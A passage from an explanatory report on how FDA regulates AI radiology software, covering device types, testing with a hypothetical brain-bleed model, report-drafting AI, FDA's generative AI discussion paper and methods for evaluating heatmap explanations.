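| Test results by subgroup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Results for each output |
| Statistical uncertainty of results | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

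"No" means only that the special controls have no separate clause for the item. A maker may still include it, and other labelling rules may require it. The reading protocol specifies when the clinician looks at the software's output (for example, during or after the first look at the image), which the word "adjunct" leaves out.

The four radiology rules also require a description of the algorithm that covers its inputs and outputs, each major component or block, and its limitations. For CADt and CADe/x, the description must also explain how the algorithm affects or relates to clinical practice or patient care. The retinal rule requires a full characterization of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms.

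This description belongs to the design and testing file, and the rules list the labelling contents separately. FDA's reviewers can therefore learn much about how the software works that the radiologist never sees. None of the five rules requires the software to explain an individual finding to the user. The closest requirement is the CADe/x clause on interpreting the output, which a maker could meet with a paragraph in the manual. Makers choose whether to show a reason for each finding, within the limits set by the device type.

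In June 2026, FDA published special controls for software that takes quantitative measurements from images and has a predetermined change control plan. The maker must describe the training data, including how people annotated it. The label must include a version history and explain how users will be told about changes. The four older radiology rules don't include these requirements, so a hospital buying a product covered by one of them may have to ask which version it is getting.

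### One brain-bleed model, two submissions

Suppose BleedFlag's model outlines each suspected bleed and gives a yes or no for the whole scan. The maker could submit the same model as a triage device or a detection device.

| | As triage | As detection |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | A flag in the worklist and an alert, with no marks on the scan | Outlines on the scan while the radiologist reads it |
| Main test | Accuracy for the whole scan, and time until a radiologist opens it | Radiologists' accuracy with and without the outlines |
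| Claim on the label | "Alerts a radiologist to scans with a suspected bleed" | "Marks areas that may contain a bleed" |
| Extra label content | Time saved | Reading protocol, inputs and outputs |
| Outside the type | Outlining the bleed | Reordering the queue or recommending a diagnosis |

For triage, say the maker tests 200 scans with bleeds, 160 large and 40 small. BleedFlag catches 158 of the large ones and 20 of the small ones. Its overall sensitivity is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 93%. For small bleeds, its sensitivity is 50%, with an interval of about 35% to 65%. With only 40 small bleeds in the test, the maker can't tell whether the software catches a third of small bleeds or two thirds. Under the special controls, the test must include enough cases in each important group to characterize the uncertainty, so the maker should probably collect more scans with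 small bleeds before filing.

The detection version needs a different experiment. Twelve radiologists might read the scans without the outlines, wait several weeks to forget the cases, and read them again with the outlines. Suppose their sensitivity rises from 92% to 95% while their specificity, the share of clean scans they correctly call clean, falls from 95% to 93%. They would catch three more of every 100 bleeds but raise two more false alarms for every 100 clean scans. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the measure the maker chose. The regulation requires the maker to specify its testing methods in advance, so it can't choose the measure with the best result afterwards.

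The CADe rule names breast cancer, breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay. It introduces them with "including", so the list doesn't obviously exclude brain bleeds, but BleedFlag would still need a suitable predicate. A small change to the screen could also move BleedFlag out of the CADe type. If the outline carried the caption "bleed, 94% likely", the software would be characterizing the finding as well as marking it, and CADe/x would fit better.

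A manufacturer that wants its software to show both a triage alert and outlines on the image needs clearance for each function, with separate evidence for each. It could release the triage version first and keep the outlines disabled until they are cleared.

### Many findings from one model

Most of these rules took shape when a product typically looked for one finding. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, September 2026) reports the clearance of a2z-Abdo-Triage, whose findings include appendicitis, kidney injury and ureteral stones. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, November 2026) describes a related product whose findings include a perforated bowel and a fractured tailbone.

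These products still fit the triage type, but their false alarms add up. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly flags 5% of the scans that don't have its target problem. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of scans with none of the ten problems would trigger at least one alert. To keep the total at 5%, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.5%. Real errors tend to cluster on the same poor images, which lowers the total somewhat. A buyer should still ask for the false alarm rate of the whole product, because it can be high even when each check's rate is low.

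An alert that names the suspected finding, such as appendicitis, is more useful than one that leaves the radiologist to wonder which of ten emergencies the software flagged. But it also gives the radiologist a diagnosis to confirm before they have started reading the images.

A device's type depends on what the software does for the clinician, so software built on a new kind of model can fit an existing type as long as its outputs stay within that type. One new kind is the foundation model, which learns from a very large body of data and can then serve many tasks with little extra training. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product built on a foundation model, which FDA cleared for detecting and localizing suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. These include lung nodules, collapsed lungs and abnormalities in the middle of the chest,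 according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026). DeepHealth presents the product as CADe.

### The attempt to remove the 510(k) step

If one model can serve many tasks, filing a separate 510(k) for each new finding can seem slow. Harrison.ai's failed petition would have removed that step in all four radiology types for makers with an earlier clearance, provided they accepted duties on monitoring, transparency and training. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It blames regulation for this low use of AI.

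The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would go well beyond updates to existing products. Entirely new software, including software with a novel architecture or new data sources, could have reached patients without FDA review. The objection is strong because foundation models make new functions easy to add. A maker could have obtained clearance for one modest detection product and then released a dozen others of the same type.

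FDA objected partly because makers would have judged their own safeguards. Carey reports that the petition gave FDA no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that FDA also argued it could not legally grant the exemption. FDA instead pointed makers to predetermined change control plans and early discussions with its reviewers. The change control plans give makers some of the speed they wanted, though much less than an exemption would have.

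### Software that drafts the report

In a report, a radiologist describes what is abnormal, where it is, how serious it looks and what appears normal. Software that drafts the whole report therefore combines outputs that the device types keep separate. If it writes "no collapsed lung", it is also ruling out a condition, which none of the four radiology device types clearly provides for.

Several companies are developing AI that drafts radiology reports. In June 2026, Aidoc announced an FDA breakthrough designation for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), published on 27 November. MedTech Dive mentions a third,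 for a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners.

FDA can grant a breakthrough designation to a device that might diagnose or treat a serious condition more effectively. The designation gives the maker closer contact with FDA and priority in review, but the maker still has to support its claims with evidence and can't sell the device based on the designation alone.

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device, meaning one whose model creates new content such as text. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) seems to contradict this, describing UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as having a function based on a large language model. The two may be using different definitions, since Innolitics says that UpDoc converses with the patient while a fixed protocol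 handles the medical work. Either way, UpDoc follows up with patients between visits, so it is not a precedent for software that drafts radiology reports.

A drafting tool can also combine results from other products. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, puts findings from AI models that a practice selects into the radiologist's own report templates (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). A practice that sets up such a tool needs to check what FDA cleared each underlying model to output. If the draft reported BleedFlag's triage alert as "acute bleeding inside the skull", it would turn an instruction to look at the scan sooner into a diagnosis that nobody had tested.

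AI-generated text is hard to test. At a 2024 advisory committee meeting, FDA scientist Badano described three methods for evaluating generative AI, according to the agency's summary. Standard benchmark datasets allow large comparisons, but a model can become too closely fitted to them. Experts can judge clinical relevance, but they are expensive and subjective. Other AI models can grade the output, with careful oversight, and Badano's team was working on using them to check the factual accuracy of AI-written radiology impressions, the short conclusions of reports.

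### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked the public how it should handle such products. Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA states that the paper doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The paper also leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do everything it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October.

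The paper sketches a chart with two axes. According to Innolitics, one axis shows how independently the software acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, as with a heart disease risk score.
2. It directs an action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis shows how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician ranks lower on this axis than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Both are fully autonomous, but an error in the second could be far worse. A directive output is still just as directive if it includes "talk to your doctor."

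A draft chest X-ray report would be hard to place on the chart because it could easily contain both information ("There is a small nodule in the right lung") and a direction to act ("Recommend CT within three months"). The consequences of an error also vary by sentence, since missing a collapsed lung is much worse than missing an old healed rib fracture. The chart may work better for individual functions than for whole reports. As the law firm WSGR notes, it doesn't determine whether software is a device, which risk class it belongs to or what evidence is binding.

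For premarket testing, FDA is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors are examined and licensed. There are too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the maker would sample the skills that matter. Innolitics lists ten elements for the first stage, benchmarking. Some concern safety, such as staying within the intended scope and indicating uncertainty. Others cover clinical knowledge, consistency over repeated runs, and performance in different patient groups. The maker would have to test the finished product as clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model.

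The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five possible methods. In increasing order of rigour, they are:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment, where the software runs on live cases but nobody uses its output in care.
3. Standardized encounters with trained actors.
4. Clinicians' judgement of the software's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study.

Shadow deployment is a good way to test software that reads chest X-rays, though testing with actors is of little use. The software could draft a report for every X-ray in a hospital for a month, and the maker could compare the drafts with the reports radiologists signed.

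FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture and training data. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting it would not authorize the model for any device use.

### How industry and others responded

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but doesn't want them to become a second classification system that decides which route a product takes. It fears that sharp steps between the chart's boxes would tempt makers to design products with a boundary in mind instead of the risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency".

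In radiology, the existing device types already work roughly as the Chamber suggests, and a maker could test a drafting tool finding by finding. But those tests would miss errors that exist only in the text, such as a correct finding placed on the wrong side of the body or two sentences that contradict each other. Drafting software seems to need both task-specific tests and some assessment of the whole report.

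Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do. More seriously, Lenz says the paper doesn't explain how a maker should define what the software is supposed to do when its outputs vary. Without that definition, nobody can set a pass mark. Aidoc's chief executive, however, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical, although a lawyer in the same article said many companies were sticking to unregulated tools because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

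The paper's most consequential question may be whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly favours this trade because a premarket study covers only one version of a device at one moment. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz observes that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

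FDA's answer to Harrison.ai partly supports her scepticism. According to Becker's Hospital Review, FDA kept the 510(k) requirement partly because post-sale monitoring has limitations. The petition asked for no review, so FDA could still accept the lighter review considered in the discussion paper. It would first need evidence that monitoring catches errors soon enough.

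## Choosing what explanation to show with a finding

US device law, including the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the special controls for the radiology device types, does not require a maker to explain an individual finding to the clinician. Confusion about this comes from a provision of the Act that depends on whether a clinician can review the reasons behind a recommendation. That provision helps decide which software counts as a device, and it does not exempt software that analyses images.

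### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, excludes some of this software from the definition of a device.

FDA explains how it reads the provision in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document from January. It replaces a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance divides the exclusion into four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

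1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely mainly on them.

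BleedFlag fails the first criterion, so it would still be a device even if its maker added an outline of the bleed, a set of similar cases and a full account of the model's calculations. The examples of devices in FDA (2026) include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and rates their severity.

The fourth criterion matters for software that works from a radiologist's report instead of the image. In one FDA example, a program uses a patient's records and latest mammography report to suggest follow-up options. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA still considers it a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation. Supplying that information could take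 the program out of FDA's device rules, so its developer has a much stronger incentive to provide it than the maker of an image-reading product does.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and by showing relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. Developers may use another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations. FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. A program that uses a radiologist's reported findings to advise on transferring a stroke patient is therefore a device, even though it doesn't analyze the scan itself.

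FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against report-drafting software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews and finalizes the text. If the software also analyses the image to generate the findings, FDA will regulate it as a device. If a product combines device and non-device functions, the statute bars FDA from regulating the non-device function as a device but lets it assess how that function affects the rest of the product.

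*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and will require companies selling such systems in Europe to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. This requirement does not prescribe a heatmap or any other particular display.

### What the maker can show

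An image-reading product gives its core prediction, such as "suspected bleed", as a yes or no, a category or a score. An explanation is additional information that helps the clinician understand that prediction.

| Choice | How the software produces it | Question it answers | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It gives only the prediction | None | The reader has to search the whole image |
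| Localization | A model draws a box or outline, or a second calculation produces a heatmap | Where? | A glance, plus time spent on false marks |
| Descriptive words | A model assigns terms such as "round" or "irregular edge" | What? | A short text to check against the image |
| Measurements | The software calculates a size or volume, usually from an outline | What, and how much? | Checking the outline behind the number |
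| Similar past cases | It searches a library for images that the model treats as alike | Why, by comparison? | Several more images to read |
| Counterfactual image | It alters the image until the prediction changes | Why? | Comparing a real image with an artificial one |

**Localization.** Boxes and outlines usually come from a model that learned from images on which people had marked the lesions. Heatmaps often come from a classifier, which gives one answer for the whole image and may have had no locations in its training data. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes a common method, Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the classifier's answer to its last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight according to how strongly the answer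 responds to it, then adds the weighted grids together and drops anything below zero:

heat at one location = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A is the grid's value at that location and w is its weight. Suppose two grids have weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Where their values are 3 and 1, the heat is 0.8 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.1. Where their values are 0 and 2, the sum is −0.6 and the map stays blank. The grids are coarse. If a grid has 7 × 7 cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a small bleed can disappear inside one.

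Other methods define importance differently. LIME hides patches of the image and records how the model's answer changes. Eigen-CAM picks out the dominant pattern in the grids without using the predicted class. In a model that checks for ten conditions, it would therefore give the same map for appendicitis as for a kidney injury, so it is a poor way to explain either one.

**Descriptive words.** A maker can train a model on radiologists' descriptions so that it labels a lung nodule "spiculated" (spiky-edged). The label is easy to check, but if a separate model produced it, the spiky edge may not have affected the cancer score. In a more transparent design, the model predicts the descriptions first and calculates the score only from them.

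A method called TCAV tests whether a model responds to a concept such as "spiculated". It uses example images to find the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the concept, then counts how often a shift in that direction raises the cancer score. If the score rises for 160 of 200 cancers, the result is 0.8. This is a global explanation, which describes the model's general behaviour. It doesn't show whether the spiky edge mattered for the nodule on a radiologist's screen, which would take a local explanation. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared local and global explanations in a study of 220 physicians.

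**Measurements.** Software can measure a bleed's volume by counting the small blocks of the scan inside its outline. A small error in the outline causes a proportionally larger error in the volume. For a round bleed 20 mm across, an outline drawn 1 mm too far out on every side overstates the width by 10% and the volume by 33%. A radiologist who sees only the number can't spot this error, so the maker should show the outline too if the device type allows it.

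Software can explain a finding by showing **similar past cases**. The model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored cases with the closest lists. The radiologist sees those images with their confirmed diagnoses. This resembles how doctors learn, but it is easy to misread. If four of the five nearest mammograms show cancer, that doesn't mean the patient's chance of cancer is 80%. Half the stored cases may be cancers, while a screening clinic might find cancer in only five of every 1,000 women. The cases may also be alike in ways that don't matter, such as coming from the same scanner.

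*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes **counterfactual images** as showing the smallest change that would alter the model's decision. For BleedFlag, a generative model might gradually edit the scan until the prediction switched from "bleed" to "no bleed". If the edit only removes a bright patch, that patch probably drove the prediction. If it also changes the shape of the skull, something is wrong with the model or the editing. The radiologist would be looking at an artificial scan of a real patient, so the maker would need to label it clearly and keep it out of the patient's record.

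*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA scientists, counts confidence scores as explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations because they do not show why the model made a prediction. The second view seems right. "94% confident" may help a radiologist decide how seriously to take an alert, but it does not explain why the model raised it.

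### Matching the explanation to the task

A more detailed explanation is not always better, partly because it takes longer to read. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment with structured attention graphs, which show how different combinations of image regions affect a prediction. Participants took 140% longer with the graphs, while ordinary heatmaps did not change their speed. An interactive version of the graphs cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so the design of the display matters as well as the type of explanation. If a radiologist normally spends 10 seconds on a mark, taking 140% longer would add 14 seconds per mark, or 14 minutes over 60 marks a day.

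Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the explanation by what the clinician will do next. According to a summary of their framework, *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, localization suits visual search, biopsy and surgical planning. Measurements and descriptive words suit decisions that depend on a threshold, such as whether an aorta is too wide. Similar cases or counterfactuals suit judgements that draw on the whole image, such as estimating a child's bone age, where there is no single abnormality to mark. Staging lung cancer may need several types together: the locations of the tumour and any spread, their sizes, and a description of whether the tumour has invaded the lining of the lung.

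An outline is probably enough for the detection version of BleedFlag, because its task is simple. Showing similar cases would add reading time without helping the radiologist find the bleed. The triage version can't mark the scan, so its maker has to put general information about its accuracy and weaknesses in the manual instead.

The maker also has to support each addition with evidence. If BleedFlag's maker added the caption "recent bleed" beside the outline, it would have to test whether the software can tell recent bleeds from old ones. The caption could also move the product into the CADe/x type, as a probability score could.

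### What makers chose, 2016 to 2023

A census published in 2024 gives a baseline for what makers show. Its three researchers identified ten FDA product codes for computer-aided triage, detection and diagnosis, then searched the 510(k), De Novo and PMA databases for every product under those codes. They recorded each product's intended use, inputs, outputs and type of algorithm from the public summaries. Two researchers reviewed each product independently, consulting the maker's online documentation in the few cases where a summary was ambiguous. They excluded products that didn't use deep learning. If the FDA had cleared several versions of a product, they used the latest.

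The study found 140 clearances for 104 products between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage products made up 59% and detection products 19%. The remaining 22% were diagnosis products, combined detection and diagnosis products, and autonomous products, which at that time had only one application. The products covered 37 diseases or conditions. Breast cancer and bleeding inside the skull had the most, with 14 products each. The bleeding products were all for triage, while the breast cancer products included all four radiology types.

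Yes-or-no predictions were by far the most common format, mainly because triage products flag a scan or don't, and detection products mark a spot or don't. Numerical scores were three times as common as categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". If a product gave both a score and a category, the researchers counted it under both formats.

Products most often offered no explanation. When they offered one, it was usually localization. Only five products used descriptive words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar past cases. None used counterfactual images.

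Many products give no explanation, but this is weak evidence of what makers prefer, because triage products are not allowed to mark the image. The roughly 43 products of other types are better evidence, since their makers had more freedom. At most 11 of them, about a quarter, offered words, measurements or similar cases, and most only showed where the finding was.

The census's count of five for measurements covers only one group of products, and the number across all cleared imaging software is probably much higher. The census left out two product codes for general image processing because they are not specifically for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, but software that measures organs or lesions often falls under those codes. The researchers also relied mostly on public summaries, which can omit what appears on the screen.

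### Is a box an explanation?

The census counted a box as an explanation because it looked at products from the user's side. If the prediction is "this scan may show a bleed", a box helps the radiologist understand it. Lago and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model must "translate its internal reasoning mechanisms in a humanly understandable way". Whether a box meets that definition depends on how the software made it, and the screen can look the same in each of these cases:

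- A detection model scores each region and flags the scan if any region scores above a threshold. The box shows which region caused the flag, but not why that region scored highly.
- One model flags the scan and a separate model draws the box. The box shows where the second model found something, and the first model may have relied on something else.
- A product's only task is to mark possible lesions. The box is then the prediction itself, with no explanation attached.

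When one model flags an X-ray and a second model outlines the finding, the outline may not show what caused the flag. For example, researchers have found models that recognized a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If such a model flagged an X-ray and a second model correctly outlined the collapsed lung, the radiologist would naturally assume that the outlined area caused the flag, when the drain did. The software could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet. A heatmap of the first model might reveal the problem by highlighting the drain, but only if the heatmap accurately reflected how the model reached its result.

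For detection products, it is more accurate to call a box the output than an explanation. If a product also gives a result for the whole scan, the box can partly explain that result, provided the maker can show that the result depends on the boxed area. A maker that can't show this should write "shows the location of suspected findings" in its materials and avoid "explains its findings". If boxes and heatmaps were excluded, at most 11 of the 104 products in the census would have an explanation. The stricter definition could reduce that number further, because a measurement or a descriptive label may also come from a separate calculation.

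### What has changed since the census

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of explanation types since October 2023, although the market has grown a great deal. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study of all 1,430 devices on FDA's AI list through the end of 2025. The study classified them by regulatory pathway, review panel and manufacturer, so it doesn't show whether explanations have become more common. The census percentages therefore describe the 2023 market, and a buyer can't assume they are current.

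Repeating the count with the same method could also miss a change in triage products. Some newer products check for nine or ten conditions, and they would count as having no explanation even if each alert named the suspected condition.

Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging, published from 2017 to 2024. In 82% of them, the researchers added the explanation after training the model, most often as a visualization such as a heatmap. Only 6% used models designed to be interpretable. Forty-five studies reported building the model into a decision support system, and few of those systems reached clinical use. These findings don't suggest that richer explanations will reach hospitals soon.

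Counterfactual images carry extra regulatory uncertainty because they usually depend on a model that creates new images, and as of September 2026 FDA had not authorized any device it regarded as generative AI. A maker could avoid that uncertainty by using counterfactuals only during development, to look for shortcuts such as the chest drain, and showing the radiologist a simpler display.

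## Testing whether an explanation is sound and useful

After choosing an explanation, a maker still has to find out whether it is accurate and whether it helps the clinician. Lago and colleagues propose a research framework of four tests, in this order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. All four authors work in FDA's device research laboratories, but the paper gives their own views rather than FDA policy, and FDA does not require makers to use the framework.

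Researchers rarely test explanations with quantitative measures. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 cancer-imaging studies, of which 193 validated their explanations. More than half of those 193 relied on experts or users, and only 10 used quantitative measures.

| Test | Question | Typical measure | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay the same when the image barely changes? | Overlap between two heatmaps | Stored images and altered copies |
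| Plausibility | Does it highlight what an expert would highlight? | Overlap between a heatmap and an expert's outline | Stored images with outlines |
| Fidelity | Does it reflect what the model used? | Change in the model's output after deleting the highlighted area | Stored images and access to the model |
| Usefulness | Do clinicians work better or faster with it? | Accuracy and reading time, with and without it | Clinicians |

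Testing in this order saves effort because the first three tests run on stored images, while testing usefulness takes clinicians' time. In an earlier version of the paper, Lago and colleagues write that explanations with low scores on the first three tests do not need to go on to human studies. If a maker is considering six heatmap methods, and the reader study for each method has 12 radiologists each read 200 scans at three minutes per scan, each study takes 120 hours of reading, or 720 hours for all six. If the computer tests eliminate four methods, the total falls to 240 hours.

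In their framework, Lago and colleagues leave the maker to define and justify a passing threshold for each application, and to decide which test matters most for it. A maker could easily choose a threshold that its product happens to meet, so it should write the thresholds down before it sees any results.

### Consistency

An explanation is consistent if it stays much the same when the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a little noise or a slight shift in the patient's position. The maker alters the image, generates a second heatmap, reverses any rotation or shift, and compares the two maps. Lago and colleagues use three measures:

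- **Intersection over union (IoU)** compares the highlighted regions. It is the area that both regions cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions).
- **Mean squared error** is the average of the squared differences between the two maps, pixel by pixel. Identical maps score 0.
- **The structural similarity index** compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical maps score 1.

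To try out the framework, the researchers compared Eigen-CAM with another heatmap method, Ablation-CAM, on a model that detects lesions in mammograms. Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records how much each removal changes the prediction. The test set was 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of them with one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew the exact position of every lesion and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients.

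The model was trained on fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius. On fatty breasts it reached an AUC of 1, which means it perfectly separated images with and without a lesion (0.5 is chance). It was tested on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder.

When the researchers changed the dose or rotated the image, the model's accuracy stayed stable, but all three similarity measures fluctuated noticeably. A maker that checked only accuracy would have missed this. One example rotated the image by 50 degrees, though, which is further than a patient is likely to move. A maker should test with changes that occur in its customers' hospitals. For a head CT, these might be a few degrees of head tilt, a different slice thickness or noisier images.

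### Plausibility

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights the area an expert would point to. The usual measure is again IoU, here between the highlighted region and an expert's outline of the lesion.

Suppose BleedFlag's maker adds a heatmap to a version that may mark the scan. On one image, the radiologist's outline of the bleed covers 100 pixels. The heatmap gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1, and the maker counts values above 0.5 as highlighted, which gives a region of 140 pixels. The two regions share 80 pixels, so:

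IoU = 80 ÷ (100 + 140 − 80) = 80 ÷ 160 = 0.5

The score depends heavily on the cut-off. If the maker lowers it to 0.2, the highlighted region might grow to 400 pixels and take in the whole bleed, for an IoU of 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. At a cut-off of 0.8, the region might shrink to 40 pixels, all inside the bleed, for an IoU of 0.4. The heatmap is the same in all three cases, so an IoU means little unless the cut-off is reported with it.

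Small lesions cause another problem because some heatmap grids are coarse. If the map highlights a single cell of 32 × 32 pixels that contains a 100-pixel bleed, the location is right, but the IoU is only about 0.1. For small lesions, the maker could also report how often the hottest point falls inside the lesion's outline.

In the mammogram experiment, Ablation-CAM scored significantly higher than Eigen-CAM on plausibility. Eigen-CAM tends to capture broad patterns across the image, so it is a poor choice for small lesions. Even the better heatmap methods may be less accurate than a specialist. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a benchmark that tested seven methods on chest X-rays, and all seven located findings significantly worse than radiologists did.

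The expert's outline may also be too narrow a standard. Radiologists look at the tissue around a lesion as well as the lesion. Lago and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to record which surrounding areas matter to them. A heatmap that highlights distorted tissue beside a tumour would score badly against the outline, even though a radiologist might find it informative.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* shows little sign that a plausible explanation wins clinicians' trust. In that study, clinicians and the software each gave reasons for a diagnosis. When they agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between the overlap in their reasons and the clinician's trust was only 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

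### Fidelity

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. A heatmap can cover the lesion exactly and still have low fidelity if the model relied on other features of the image. There are several ways to test fidelity.

**Deletion.** The maker blanks out the area highlighted by the heatmap and runs the model again. Suppose BleedFlag gives a scan a score of 0.94 for bleeding. Blanking the hottest patch lowers the score to 0.40, while blanking a random patch of the same size lowers it only to 0.92, so the model evidently relied on the hottest patch. If the score had fallen only to 0.91, the heatmap would have highlighted an area that barely affected it. The random patch is a necessary comparison because any blank square makes the scan look unlike the training images, which can change the score by itself. In a longer version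 of the test, the maker removes areas one after another in order of importance and tracks the score.

In a **randomization** test, the maker scrambles the model's learned settings and generates the heatmap again. A faithful heatmap should change, because scrambling erases what the model learned. Elangovan and Ting cite research in which one popular method, guided backpropagation, failed this kind of test. It traced outlines in the image, much like an edge detector, regardless of what the model had learned.

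The maker can test an explanation method by applying it to a simple model whose reasoning is already known, such as a decision tree, and checking whether the explanation matches that reasoning. This tests the method in general, so a good result doesn't guarantee that it works on a large neural network.

In the mammogram experiment, blanking the region a heatmap marked as hottest lowered the model's accuracy when the heatmap came from Ablation-CAM but not when it came from Eigen-CAM, so the model did not need the area that Eigen-CAM highlighted. Randomizing the model's layers lowered accuracy regardless of the heatmap method, because a scrambled model performs badly. For that test, the maker has to check how the heatmap changes as well as how accuracy changes.

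Lago and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in accuracy can have causes other than a change in the model's reasoning. One of their illustrations seems doubtful. They present it as an example of higher fidelity because removing the hottest region changed the heatmap a great deal. But the prediction stayed the same, which is a warning sign under the deletion test.

Screening out implausible explanations before testing their fidelity can also hide faults in a model. If a model recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, a heatmap that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, because no radiologist would diagnose a collapsed lung from its treatment. A maker that rejected this heatmap as implausible could end up with a less faithful one that happens to highlight the lung, and never discover that the model relies on the drain.

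Lago and colleagues give a similar example and say that makers should evaluate the two properties independently, which is hard to reconcile with their fixed order. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* treats plausibility as important but not indispensable, and says that explanation methods need faithfulness built in. Both tests use stored images, so running both takes little effort. If a heatmap is faithful but implausible, the maker should probably fix the model before looking for a better heatmap.

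### One model, two heatmap methods

Elangovan and Ting argue that the stability of an explanation depends on both the model and the heatmap method, so any claim that a model's explanations are stable must name the method.

Researchers trained three common network designs to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They saved each network after training only its final part on the X-rays, and again after further training of the deeper layers. They then generated heatmaps from both versions and measured the overlap. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

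| Network | IoU with LayerCAM | IoU with Grad-CAM++ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
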